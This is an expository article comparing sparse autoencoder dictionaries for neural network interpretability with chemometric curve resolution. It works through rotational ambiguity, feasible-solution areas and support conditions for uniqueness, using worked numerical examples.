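# Are feature dictionaries learned from neural networks unique? Evidence from chemometrics, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

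## Mixtures, dictionaries and what uniqueness would mean

A neural network turns each input into long vectors of numbers. Researchers try to understand the network by breaking those vectors into simpler parts that a person can interpret. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns a *dictionary*, which is a list of directions whose weighted sums reproduce the vectors. If many different dictionaries reproduce the vectors equally well, an explanation of the network based on one of them partly reflects an arbitrary choice. Analytical chemists have worked on a problem with the same algebraic form since 1971, when they began to recover the spectra of pure substances from the spectra of mixtures. They have a well-developed theory of when the answer is unique.

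### The chemist's problem

A spectrum records how strongly a sample absorbs light at each of many wavelengths. By the Lambert-Beer law, a substance absorbs in proportion to its concentration, and the absorptions of several substances in one sample add up. Suppose one unit of substance A absorbs (4, 2, 0) at three wavelengths and one unit of substance B absorbs (0, 1, 3). A sample with two units of A and one of B then gives the spectrum (8, 5, 3). The chemist has only this spectrum and others taken at different times during the same reaction, and wants to work out the two substances and their amounts from them.

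With the measured spectra stacked as the rows of a matrix $D$, the law reads

$$D = C S^{T}$$

plus a matrix of measurement errors. Each column of $C$ is the concentration of one substance across the samples, and each row of $S^{T}$ is the spectrum of one pure substance. Chemists call the task of finding $C$ and $S$ from $D$ *curve resolution*. The review *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* traces it to Lawton and Sylvestre, who studied two-compound mixtures under ultraviolet light and required that no concentration and no absorption be negative.

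The number of substances is usually small. *On the analysis and computation of the area of feasible solutions*, a 2015 review by Sawall, Jürß and colleagues, covers systems of two, three and four components. One of its data sets follows the formation of a rhodium catalyst through 977 infrared spectra, each with 481 channels. Two components dominate it, so about 470,000 measurements reduce to two spectra and two concentration curves, which together contain about 2,900 numbers.

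### The sparse autoencoder

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input, such as one token (a word or a piece of a word). An SAE passes the activation $x$ through an encoder and then a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ is the *code*, a list of strengths of which most are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and a *feature* is one such direction together with its strength on each input. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to make a loss small across many tokens. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it, apart from an auxiliary term that some designs need, as

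$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, R(z)$$

(they use another letter for $R$). The first term measures the reconstruction error, $R$ penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

The common designs differ in the function $\sigma$ and the penalty $R$. For example, the encoder might compute the raw values 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.9 for four features.

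ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which gives the code (3.0, 0.4, 0, 0.9). It is usually paired with the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, which is 4.3 here. Counting the non-zero strengths would express the goal more directly, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the derivative of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no useful signal from it. With L1, training can lower the penalty by weakening features that belong in the code, which makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

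A *TopK SAE* keeps only the $k$ largest values. With $k = 2$ the code is (3.0, 0, 0, 0.9). This design needs no sparsity penalty and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly, but that number is the same for simple and complicated tokens.

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If all the thresholds were 0.5, the code would again be (3.0, 0, 0, 0.9). If they were 1.0, only the 3.0 would remain. The number of active features can therefore vary from token to token. Training penalises the number of non-zero strengths, using an approximate gradient, and the researcher has to tune $\lambda$ to reach a chosen average number of active features.

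### What corresponds to what

If the activations are the rows of a matrix $X$ and the codes are the rows of $Z$, then, ignoring biases, the SAE's model is $X \approx Z\,W_{\text{dec}}^{T}$, which has the same form as $D = CS^{T}$.

| | Curve resolution | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| One row of data | spectrum of a sample | activation for a token |
| The parts that add up | pure spectra | feature directions |
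| Their weights | concentrations | code |
| Signs | spectra and concentrations nonnegative | code usually nonnegative, directions free |
| Number of parts | few, often two to four | usually more than the activation has dimensions |

Nobody appears to have applied the chemists' theory to SAEs in print, so this correspondence rests on the shared form of the equations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) draws a related parallel, treating the SAE as an estimator for dictionary learning, the older statistical problem of finding a dictionary that gives every signal a sparse code.

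Two differences limit how far results carry over from chemometrics to SAEs. The first is that fewer quantities in an SAE have to be nonnegative. A chemist can reject a candidate solution if any spectrum or concentration is negative. In an SAE, only the code can be checked this way, because the entries of a direction can have either sign. Nonnegative codes also mean that an SAE needs two features to represent a concept and its opposite along one line, and Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions.

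The other difference is the number of parts. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, a language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features, or 128 per dimension, with about 44 active on an average token. Researchers train dictionaries this wide because of the *superposition* hypothesis, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this topic.

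This changes the problem even for someone who already knows the dictionary. A chemist who knows two distinct pure spectra can solve for the two concentrations by ordinary linear algebra. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions of unit length in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. The three add up to zero, so the nonnegative codes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) produce exactly the same activation. Only a preference for fewer active features selects (2, 0, 0), so sparsity has to make the code unique, as the small number of components does in chemistry.

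### Order and scale

Two harmless ambiguities remain in every version of the problem. The first is the *permutation ambiguity*: substances A and B can be listed in either order. The second is the *scale ambiguity*, which Sawall and colleagues call multiplicative. For example, doubling A's spectrum to (8, 4, 0) and halving its concentration to one unit leaves the mixture at (8, 5, 3). Chemists call a factorization unique when these are the only ambiguities left.

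In an SAE with an L1 penalty, researchers fix every direction at length one. Otherwise, dividing every strength by 100 and making every direction 100 times longer would keep the reconstruction the same and cut the penalty to a hundredth, with no gain in sparsity. Where a design allows negative strengths, a direction and its strength can also change sign together, which is harmless.

We call factors *identifiable* if the data and the constraints determine them up to order and scale, and up to sign where the code permits it. Sometimes one can also mix the factors through an invertible matrix and keep the same fit, but unlike those other changes, mixing alters what the factors mean. Chemists call this freedom *rotational ambiguity*.

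### Three questions about uniqueness

"Is the dictionary unique?" can stand for three separate questions:

- Does retraining return the same dictionary?
- Do the data and the constraints admit only one dictionary?
- Is it the dictionary that the network uses?

An SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. *Seed stability* is the degree to which retraining with a new seed produces the same features. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines *statistical identifiability* as consistency across runs in the limit of unlimited data. For SAEs, the definition requires the dictionaries from two runs to match within some tolerance after reordering and sign changes, and the codes to do the same for almost every input. The property is more meaningful when the tolerances are smaller.

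The definition includes a condition on codes because a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. The same paper proves that, with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally accurately while activating different features on the same inputs. The definition is practical because anyone can test it on real activations by training twice and comparing the results.

The *feasible set* contains every factorization that fits the data equally well and obeys the stated constraints. The dictionary is identifiable if all members of this set are the same up to order and scale. This is a mathematical property of the data and constraints and does not depend on any training run, so retraining gives only imperfect evidence about it. A procedure that always starts from the same point will keep returning the same dictionary, even if the feasible set is very large. Training can also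 stall in different places on different runs when only one best dictionary exists.

Chemists routinely meet the first of these cases. They can get a single answer by adding a preference, such as one for smooth concentration curves, but the other nonnegative factorizations still fit the measurements. Sawall and colleagues warn that even with suitable preferences and weights, the methods do not always find the chemically correct solution. Their alternative is to compute the full range of possible answers.

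**The network's own dictionary.** Nelson, Fumero and colleagues use *structural identifiability* to mean that the learned representation matches some unobserved part of the process that generated the data. In chemistry, that part is the set of substances in the flask, and a chemist can sometimes buy one of them and measure its spectrum. Language models have no such reference sample, and Nelson and colleagues point out in their SAE paper that nobody can evaluate this form of identifiability directly without access to the true concepts.

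Even a correct match would not show that the network relies on the feature. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on six levels, separate recovering a direction from showing that the network relies on it. Showing reliance requires an intervention that removes or strengthens the feature and tests whether behaviour changes through the pathway that the explanation names.

If retraining produces a different dictionary, that is evidence against a match with the network's own dictionary. Suppose two runs return dictionaries of the same size that are a distance $d$ apart after the best reordering. A true dictionary of that size cannot be closer than $d/2$ to both, so at least one run is off by $d/2$ or more. If both fit equally well, the fit cannot show which. Nelson and colleagues therefore call run-to-run identifiability a prerequisite for recovering any ground truth.

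The argument is about whole dictionaries and is weaker for single features. If the network uses far more components than the SAE has room for, two runs could return different selections of real components. A feature that appears in both runs is also no less credible because other features differ.

Getting the same dictionary on retraining proves much less. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method that many curve resolution techniques build on, returns the same vectors for the same data, apart from sign and some special cases. For a matrix of spectra, the entries of the leading vector typically all have one sign. Every later vector must be perpendicular to it and so has entries of both signs, which no real absorption spectrum can have. The vectors are therefore repeatable but are not the spectra of the pure substances. The same risk applies to SAEs because every run minimises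 the same loss. If that loss is lower for a description other than the network's own, all the runs can converge on the same wrong description.

### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* when it is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set includes every feature an explanation would need, and an atomic set has no features that divide into smaller ones. A unique set may be neither complete nor atomic. For example, if two substances always occur in a fixed ratio, a list of supposedly pure spectra could be the only one that fits the data and still contain a blend of the two.

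Interpretability researchers hoped to find canonical units because reverse-engineering a network requires identifying its parts. Individual neurons were the first candidates, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. SAEs produced features that looked much cleaner, and Leask and colleagues credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) with the conjecture that a large enough SAE might find a model's "true features".

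If that were so, two laboratories studying one model would be discussing the same objects, and they would not have to describe the same feature again after every training run. Completeness would matter especially for oversight, because failing to find a feature linked to deception is reassuring only if the list leaves nothing out. Nelson and colleagues regard identifiability as close to a minimum requirement, given that people use SAEs to steer and oversee models.

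Researchers now dispute this hope. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing the random seed changes the set of features an SAE learns. They recommend treating those features as a useful decomposition instead of a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues concluded from their tests that SAEs are neither complete nor atomic, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. By contrast, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a uniqueness theorem under explicit assumptions about how a model represents its inputs, and report that many features persist as dictionaries grow.

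## How one data set admits a range of factorizations

The dispute over SAE features is partly about how much the factors can vary while still fitting the data well. For a mixture of two substances, one can calculate this range by hand. The same calculation, with one constraint removed, applies to feature directions that may have negative entries.

### Inserting a matrix between the factors

Let $s$ be the number of components and $T$ any invertible $s \times s$ matrix. Because $T^{-1}T$ is the identity matrix, placing it between the two factors leaves their product unchanged:

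$$D = C S^{T} = (C\,T^{-1})(T\,S^{T})$$

(The superscript in $S^{T}$ still means a transpose.) The rows of $T S^{T}$ are new candidate spectra, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and the columns of $C T^{-1}$ are the corresponding concentrations. Unless $T$ only changes scale and order, the new factors describe different substances. If neither factor has negative entries, a chemist cannot rule out the new factorization from the data.

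The term "rotational ambiguity" uses "rotational" loosely. Tauler (2001), in *Calculation of maximum and minimum band boundaries of feasible solutions*, calls $T$ a rotation matrix but requires only that it be invertible, so it may stretch and skew as well as rotate. Paatero, Hopke and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding and controlling rotations in factor analytic models*, use the similar term "rotational indeterminacy".

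The singular value decomposition shows how many unknowns there are. It writes noise-free data from $s$ independent components as $D = U\Sigma V^{T}$, where the $s$ columns of $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length one. Every pure spectrum must be a weighted sum of those $s$ vectors, so every candidate factorization has the form

$$C = U\Sigma\,T^{-1}, \qquad S^{T} = T\,V^{T}$$

The data determine $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, which leaves only the $s^2$ entries of $T$ unknown. For the rhodium measurements described earlier, this reduces the number of unknowns from about 2,900 to four. Two of those four only set the scale of the two spectra. In general, $s(s-1)$ entries matter: two for two components and six for three.

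A strict rotation would be unsuitable here because it would keep the vectors in $V$ perpendicular, and two nonnegative spectra are perpendicular only if they do not overlap at any wavelength.

The size of $T$ does not depend on how many spectra the chemist measures. Further samples narrow the choice of $T$ only if they add inequalities that rule out some of the remaining options, and many samples do not.

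### A worked example with two substances

Take two substances with spectra $s_1 = (4, 2, 1)$ and $s_2 = (1, 2, 4)$, and three samples that contain them in the amounts (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). The measured data are

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.4 & 2 & 1.6 \\ 2.5 & 2 & 2.5 \\ 1.6 & 2 & 3.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

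Now replace the spectra by $s_1 + a\,s_2$ and $s_2 + b\,s_1$. The matrix that does this, and its inverse, are

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & a \\ b & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-ab}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -a \\ -b & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $C$ by $T^{-1}$ gives the new concentrations. A sample that held the amounts $c_1$ and $c_2$ now holds

$$c_1' = \frac{c_1 - b\,c_2}{1-ab}, \qquad c_2' = \frac{c_2 - a\,c_1}{1-ab}$$

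The product is still $D$ for every $a$ and $b$ with $ab \neq 1$. Only the signs can exclude a pair.

The new first spectrum is $(4+a,\; 2+2a,\; 1+4a)$. As $a$ falls, the third entry reaches zero first, at $a = -1/4$, so $a$ cannot go below that value. By symmetry, neither can $b$. The upper limits come from the concentrations. When $ab$ is below 1, $c_1'$ is nonnegative only if $b$ is at most $c_1/c_2$ in every sample. That ratio is 4, 1 and 1/4 in the three samples, so $b$ can be at most 1/4, and the same argument gives the same upper limit for $a$. When $ab$ is above 1, the signs in the fractions reverse and both $a$ and $b$ must be at least 4. Those solutions repeat earlier ones with the two substances in the other order.

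So $a$ and $b$ can each take any value from $-1/4$ to $1/4$, independently of each other. Only $a = b = 0$ gives the true spectra. With $a = b = 1/4$ the factorization is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of the product is 0.8 × (4.25, 2.5, 2) = (3.4, 2, 1.6), as measured. The second row is 0.4 × (6.25, 5, 6.25) = (2.5, 2, 2.5), and the third mirrors the first. The table lists this solution, the true one and the opposite extreme.

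| | $a = b = -1/4$ | $a = b = 0$ (true) | $a = b = 1/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum 1 | (3.75, 1.5, 0) | (4, 2, 1) | (4.25, 2.5, 2) |
| Spectrum 2 | (0, 1.5, 3.75) | (1, 2, 4) | (2, 2.5, 4.25) |
| Amounts in sample 1 | 0.91 and 0.43 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Amounts in sample 2 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Angle between the spectra | 82° | 55° | 35° |

These solutions would lead a chemist to different conclusions. With $a = b = 1/4$, samples 1 and 3 look like pure substances. With $a = b = -1/4$, substance 1 appears not to absorb at the third wavelength. Both conclusions are false, even though both solutions fit the data exactly. More generally, Tauler notes that nonnegativity narrows the range of solutions considerably, but not enough to make the answer unique.

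The example also shows which new samples would narrow the range of factorizations. A sample with amounts (0.6, 0.4) would add no restriction, because the existing samples are already more restrictive. A sample with amounts (0.9, 0.1) would lower the upper limit on $a$ from 1/4 to 1/9. Samples closer to pure would tighten the limits further.

### Directions that may be negative

To match an SAE, whose directions are free in sign, we drop nonnegativity of the spectra. In the example this removes both lower limits. What remains is $a \le 1/4$, $b \le 1/4$ and $ab < 1$. With $a = b = -1/2$, for instance, the data split as

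$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0.8 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 3.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The feasible set is now unbounded, since $a$ can be $-10$ or any number below that, provided that $b$ stays above $1/a$. Fixing every direction at length one, as SAEs with an L1 penalty do, bounds the numbers but hardly restricts the directions. The angle between the two directions, previously limited to between 35 and 82 degrees, can now be anything from 35 to just under 180 degrees.

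Outside chemistry, researchers call the problem with two nonnegative factors *nonnegative matrix factorization* (NMF), and the version with only one nonnegative factor *semi-NMF*. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, explain that semi-NMF is never identifiable without further requirements, even if the nonnegative codes of each sample must also add up to one. Their construction works for any number $r$ of directions. It moves each direction $w_k$ away from the average $\bar{w}$ of all the directions and adjusts the codes $h_k$ to compensate:

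$$w_k' = w_k + \alpha\,(w_k - \bar{w}), \qquad h_k' = \frac{h_k + \alpha/r}{1+\alpha}$$

The new codes are nonnegative for every $\alpha \ge 0$, they still add up to one, and the reconstruction is the same. In the example above, $\alpha = 1$ gives the directions (5.5, 2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 2, 5.5), with codes of 0.65 and 0.35 for the first sample.

The formula for $h_k'$ also shows how an SAE's sparsity penalty affects the directions. For any $\alpha$ above zero, every code that was zero becomes positive, so moving the directions outward in this way destroys sparsity. A penalty on activity therefore pushes the directions inward, toward the tightest pair that still surrounds the data. In the example, if we set the directions to length one and add up the strengths over the three samples, the L1 penalty is 13.7 for the true spectra and 12.8 for $a = b = 1/4$. Training with this penalty would therefore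 favour the wrong solution, whose "pure" spectra are really mixtures, because no sample in the example truly has a sparse code.

Adding one more direction removes even the limits that nonnegative codes impose. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that any factorization with $k$ signed directions and signed codes can be turned into one with $k + 1$ directions and nonnegative codes. They proceed as follows:

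1. Add a direction equal to minus the sum of the existing $k$ directions, so that all $k + 1$ add up to zero.
2. Give the new direction a strength of zero on every sample.
3. On each sample, raise all $k + 1$ strengths by the same amount, just enough to remove the negative ones.

Step 3 does not change the reconstruction because the directions cancel. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so they could be fitted exactly using 769 directions with nonnegative codes, and the first 768 directions could be any linearly independent set. Nonnegative codes alone cannot determine the dictionary of an SAE, which usually has even more directions, so sparsity or some other constraint must do so.

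Some interpretability researchers use semi-NMF directly. Barez and colleagues explain that classical NMF does not suit network activations, which can be negative, and that shifting the data to remove negative values may distort its structure. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) factored neuron activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small into 100 to 400 signed directions with nonnegative codes. They then amplified single features while the model wrote, and had another language model grade whether the text moved toward the feature's concept and stayed fluent. Their features did better on this test than features from public SAEs and directions computed from labelled examples, and detected concepts about as well as the public SAE features.

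These results make semi-NMF a serious alternative to SAEs, but they do not show whether its factorization is unique. Steering can show that a direction affects the output, but a nearby direction from the same feasible set might have much the same effect. Shafran and colleagues do narrow the feasible set by keeping only the largest entries of each direction and setting the rest to zero, because mixing two such directions would usually make some of those zeros nonzero.

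### From two intervals to an area

Lawton and Sylvestre analyzed the two-component case in their 1971 paper. They described each candidate spectrum by its weights on the two leading singular vectors and plotted one weight against the other. The feasible spectra form two wedges that start at the origin, because any positive multiple of a feasible spectrum is also feasible.

Fixing the first weight at 1 removes this freedom of scale and cuts each wedge down to an interval. In the worked example, the singular vectors are proportional to (2.5, 2, 2.5) and (1, 0, −1), so, apart from scale, every candidate spectrum is

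$$(2.5,\; 2,\; 2.5) + x\,(1,\; 0,\; -1)$$

The three samples lie at $x$ = 0.9, 0 and −0.9, and the true spectra at 1.5 and −1.5. A spectrum has no negative entries when $x$ is between −2.5 and 2.5. All the samples must lie between the two pure spectra, or some concentration would be negative. One spectrum can therefore be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.5 and the other from −2.5 to −0.9. In their 2015 review, Sawall and colleagues give formulas for all four endpoints and note that any choice from one interval can be paired with any choice from the other.

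Chemists call this pair of intervals the *area of feasible solutions*. In general, it is the set of all spectra that occur in at least one feasible factorization, with each spectrum written as a point with $s - 1$ coordinates. It is a region of the plane for three components and a region of three-dimensional space for four. The concentration curves have a corresponding area. Sawall, Schröder and colleagues write in *On the ambiguity underlying multivariate curve resolution methods* that Abdollahi, Maeder and Tauler introduced the term in 2009 with a slightly different meaning.

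Borgen and Kowalski worked out the three-component case in 1985, with a geometric construction that chemists now call a *Borgen plot*. Rajkó (2006), in *Natural duality in minimal constrained self modeling curve resolution*, recalls that Borgen's concepts were hard to understand and implement, and that several chemometricians turned to approximate methods instead. In 2005 Rajkó and István gave the construction a clearer interpretation and used tools from computational geometry to carry it out.

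### A triangle between two polygons

With three components, each spectrum is a point in a plane, and a Borgen plot starts from two polygons in that plane.

The **inner polygon** is the smallest convex shape that contains the points of all measured spectra. The **outer polygon** contains every point whose spectrum has no negative entry. Each wavelength contributes one straight line that candidate spectra may not cross, and the lines nearest the centre form the outer polygon's boundary.

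Three candidate pure spectra are the corners of a triangle. A sample lies inside the triangle, or on its edge, exactly when it is a mixture of the corners in nonnegative amounts. A feasible factorization is therefore a triangle that contains the inner polygon and fits inside the outer one. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call this a *nested polytope problem*, where a polytope is the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. With two components, the polygons and the triangle all become line segments. In the worked example, the inner segment runs from −0.9 to 0.9 and the outer one from −2.5 to 2.5. With four components, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron that contains an inner solid and fits inside an outer one.

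To test a candidate spectrum, one draws the two lines from its point that just touch the inner polygon on either side, and extends them to the boundary of the outer polygon. If the candidate and the two endpoints form a triangle that contains the inner polygon, the candidate belongs to the area of feasible solutions. Otherwise it does not, because no other triangle with the candidate as a vertex will work.

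Many nonnegative spectra fail this test. Sawall, Schröder and colleagues simulate a reaction in which one substance turns into a second and the second into a third. The point (1, 0) lies inside the outer polygon, so its spectrum is nonnegative. They try two triangles with a corner there. One stays inside the outer polygon but cuts through the inner one, which makes a concentration negative. The other surrounds the inner polygon but has a corner outside the outer one, which makes a spectrum negative. The point (1.5, −0.5) can be a corner of a triangle that meets both conditions, and the other two corners can still move once that point is fixed.

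The 2015 review reports that the area for measured three-component data is either three separate patches or a single ring around the origin. With three patches, each substance has its own range of possible spectra. A ring makes the ambiguity more serious, because the candidates for one substance connect continuously to those for another.

The picture also shows how zeros in the data remove freedom. If the triangle touches neither polygon, each of its three corners can move a little in any direction. This gives six free coordinates, the same six numbers that $T$ leaves free for three components. Contact with either polygon blocks some of these movements. When a sample lies on an edge of the triangle, the substance at the opposite corner is absent from that sample, and the edge cannot move inward. When a corner of the triangle lies on the outer boundary, that pure spectrum is zero at some wavelength,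 and the corner cannot move outward.

Where the inner polygon touches the outer one, the triangle must either have a corner or run along the outer boundary. Gillis and Rajkó give an example in which only one triangle fits. The outer polygon is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The inner polygon has corners at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which lie on the bottom and left sides of the square, and at (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). A triangle with a corner at either of the first two points cannot cover the other three, so the triangle must have one edge along the bottom of the square and one along its left side. These edges meet at (0, 0). The triangle can cover (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25) only if its other two corners are as far out as the square allows, at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

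With two components, the factorization is unique only if the inner and outer segments coincide. In the worked example they are far apart, with gaps of 1.6 at both ends. If directions may be negative, there is no outer boundary, and any sufficiently large triangle gives a valid factorization.

A tight fit can also leave several separate answers. *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes one hexagon inside another, sized so that exactly four triangles fit between them. When the inner hexagon is smaller, infinitely many triangles fit. In the case with four, small changes cannot turn one triangle into another without making the fit worse or breaking a sign constraint. A program that improves an initial guess step by step could therefore return different answers from different starting points, although each answer would look rigid on its own.

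## When zeros and pure samples leave one answer

Two small changes to the worked example with two substances remove half of its freedom. Suppose substance 1 does not absorb at the third wavelength, so its spectrum is (4, 2, 0) instead of (4, 2, 1). Suppose also that the chemist has a fourth sample, which contains one unit of substance 1 and nothing else. With this sample in the first row, the data are

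$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 3.4 & 2 & 0.8 \\ 2.5 & 2 & 2 \\ 1.6 & 2 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The candidate spectra are again $s_1 + a\,s_2$ and $s_2 + b\,s_1$. The third entry of the first candidate is $4a$, so $a$ cannot be negative. In the pure sample, the amount of the second substance becomes $-a/(1-ab)$, so $a$ cannot be positive either and must be 0. Either change alone would only have halved the range of $a$. The limits on $b$ are still −1/4 and 1/4.

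| | $b = -1/4$ | $b = 0$ (true) | $b = 1/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum 1 | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Spectrum 2 | (0, 1.5, 4) | (1, 2, 4) | (2, 2.5, 4) |
| Amounts of substance 1 | 1, 0.85, 0.625, 0.4 | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 0.75, 0.375, 0 |
| Amounts of substance 2 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |

The chemist now knows the spectrum of substance 1 and how the amount of substance 2 varies across the samples. The spectrum of substance 2 and the amounts of substance 1 remain uncertain.

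### Full, partial and fractional uniqueness

Gillis and Rajkó set out the terms chemists use for these intermediate cases. A *profile* is the spectrum or the concentration curve of one component.

- **Full uniqueness:** the data and constraints determine every profile of every component.
- **Partial uniqueness:** they determine both profiles of at least one component, but not of all.
- **Fractional uniqueness:** they determine one profile of a component but not necessarily the other.

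The example has fractional uniqueness for both substances. Partial uniqueness cannot occur with two components, because fixing both profiles of substance 1 requires $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, which fixes everything else. Gillis and Rajkó use the term *partial identifiability* for any case in which some profiles are determined, and most of their theorems concern one profile at a time.

De Juan, Jaumot and Tauler (2014), in *Multivariate Curve Resolution (MCR). Solving the mixture analysis problem*, argue that ambiguity is a property of each profile rather than of the whole solution, and that a chemist interested in one substance can accept a solution that leaves the others poorly defined.

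### Why one support must not contain another

The pattern of zeros explains why $b$ stayed free. The *support* of a concentration curve is the set of samples in which the substance is present, and the support of a spectrum is the set of wavelengths at which it absorbs. Writing $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the columns of $C$, we can move a little of one component into the other:

$$c_1 s_1^{T} + c_2 s_2^{T} = (c_1 - \epsilon\,c_2)\,s_1^{T} + c_2\,(s_2 + \epsilon\,s_1)^{T}$$

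The new spectrum is nonnegative for any positive $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the new concentrations are negative only in samples that contain substance 2 but not substance 1. If there are no such samples, the data determine neither $c_1$ nor $s_2$.

This argument proves that a profile is identifiable only if its support does not contain the support of another profile in the same factor. According to Gillis and Rajkó, researchers had rediscovered this condition several times for full uniqueness, but nobody seemed to have published the version for a single profile. In the example, substance 1 is present in all four samples and substance 2 in only three, so the amounts of substance 1 fail the condition. Spectrum 2 covers three wavelengths and spectrum 1 only two, so spectrum 2 fails as well. The other two profiles meet the condition, and the data determine both.

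With two components, the condition is also sufficient. Full uniqueness then requires each substance to be present in some sample without the other, and to absorb at some wavelength where the other does not. With three or more components, a profile can meet the condition and still not be unique.

### Windows in a chromatogram

Chromatography produces many useful zeros. A mixture passes through a column that holds some substances back longer than others, so they emerge one after another, with some overlap. A detector records a spectrum at each moment. Each substance is present only during a window of time, so its concentration is zero outside that window.

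A stretch of time in which only one substance emerges is a *selective region*, where the chemist can read off that substance's spectrum directly. More often, several substances are present and others are absent. The number of independent spectra in such a stretch is its *local rank*. Chemists find these stretches by computing the rank of parts of the data matrix, for example with evolving factor analysis, which tracks components as they appear and disappear during the run. They rarely know that a concentration is exactly zero. Tauler prefers to require values below a small threshold, because a strict zero can be too strong a constraint.

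De Juan and colleagues give an example from imaging, where pixels take the place of moments in time. They split a Raman image of an emulsion, with 3,600 pixels and 253 spectral channels, into four components. Nonnegativity alone left some ambiguity. The solution became unique once they specified which components were absent from which pixels, though its reliability depends on whether those components were really absent.

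Manne (1995), in *On the resolution problem in hyphenated chromatography*, gave general conditions under which such windows are enough. Akbari and Abdollahi (2013), in *Investigation and visualization of resolution theorems in self modeling curve resolution*, count three resolution theorems and note that they had attracted little attention. Manne, Shen and Liang (1999), in *Subwindow factor analysis*, restate one of them, which is that the spectrum of a target substance can be calculated if, for every interfering substance, some part of the target's window is free of that substance. These parts can differ from one interfering substance to another, so the target never has to appear alone.

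Their method shows why this is enough. Suppose the target overlaps with substance A early in its window and with substance B late. The early spectra all lie in the plane spanned by the spectra of the target and A, and the late ones in the plane spanned by those of the target and B. If the three substances' spectra are linearly independent, the two planes share only one line, which gives the target's spectrum up to scale. With more interfering substances, the planes become larger subspaces and the argument is the same.

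Manne and colleagues tested the method on four overlapping hydrocarbons in a recording of air pollutants. They scored the agreement between the early and late subspaces, where 1 means that the subspaces share a direction exactly. The score was above 0.99 for every substance. For the two middle substances, the next-best pair of directions scored only 0.39 and 0.20, so in each case the subspaces shared just one direction.

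The method fails for an *embedded* peak, a substance present only while another one is. Manne showed that without a further model of the data, one cannot recover the spectrum of the embedded substance or the concentration curve of the surrounding one. The support condition excludes these same two profiles. In the worked example, substance 2 is embedded in substance 1.

### Uniqueness from nonnegativity alone

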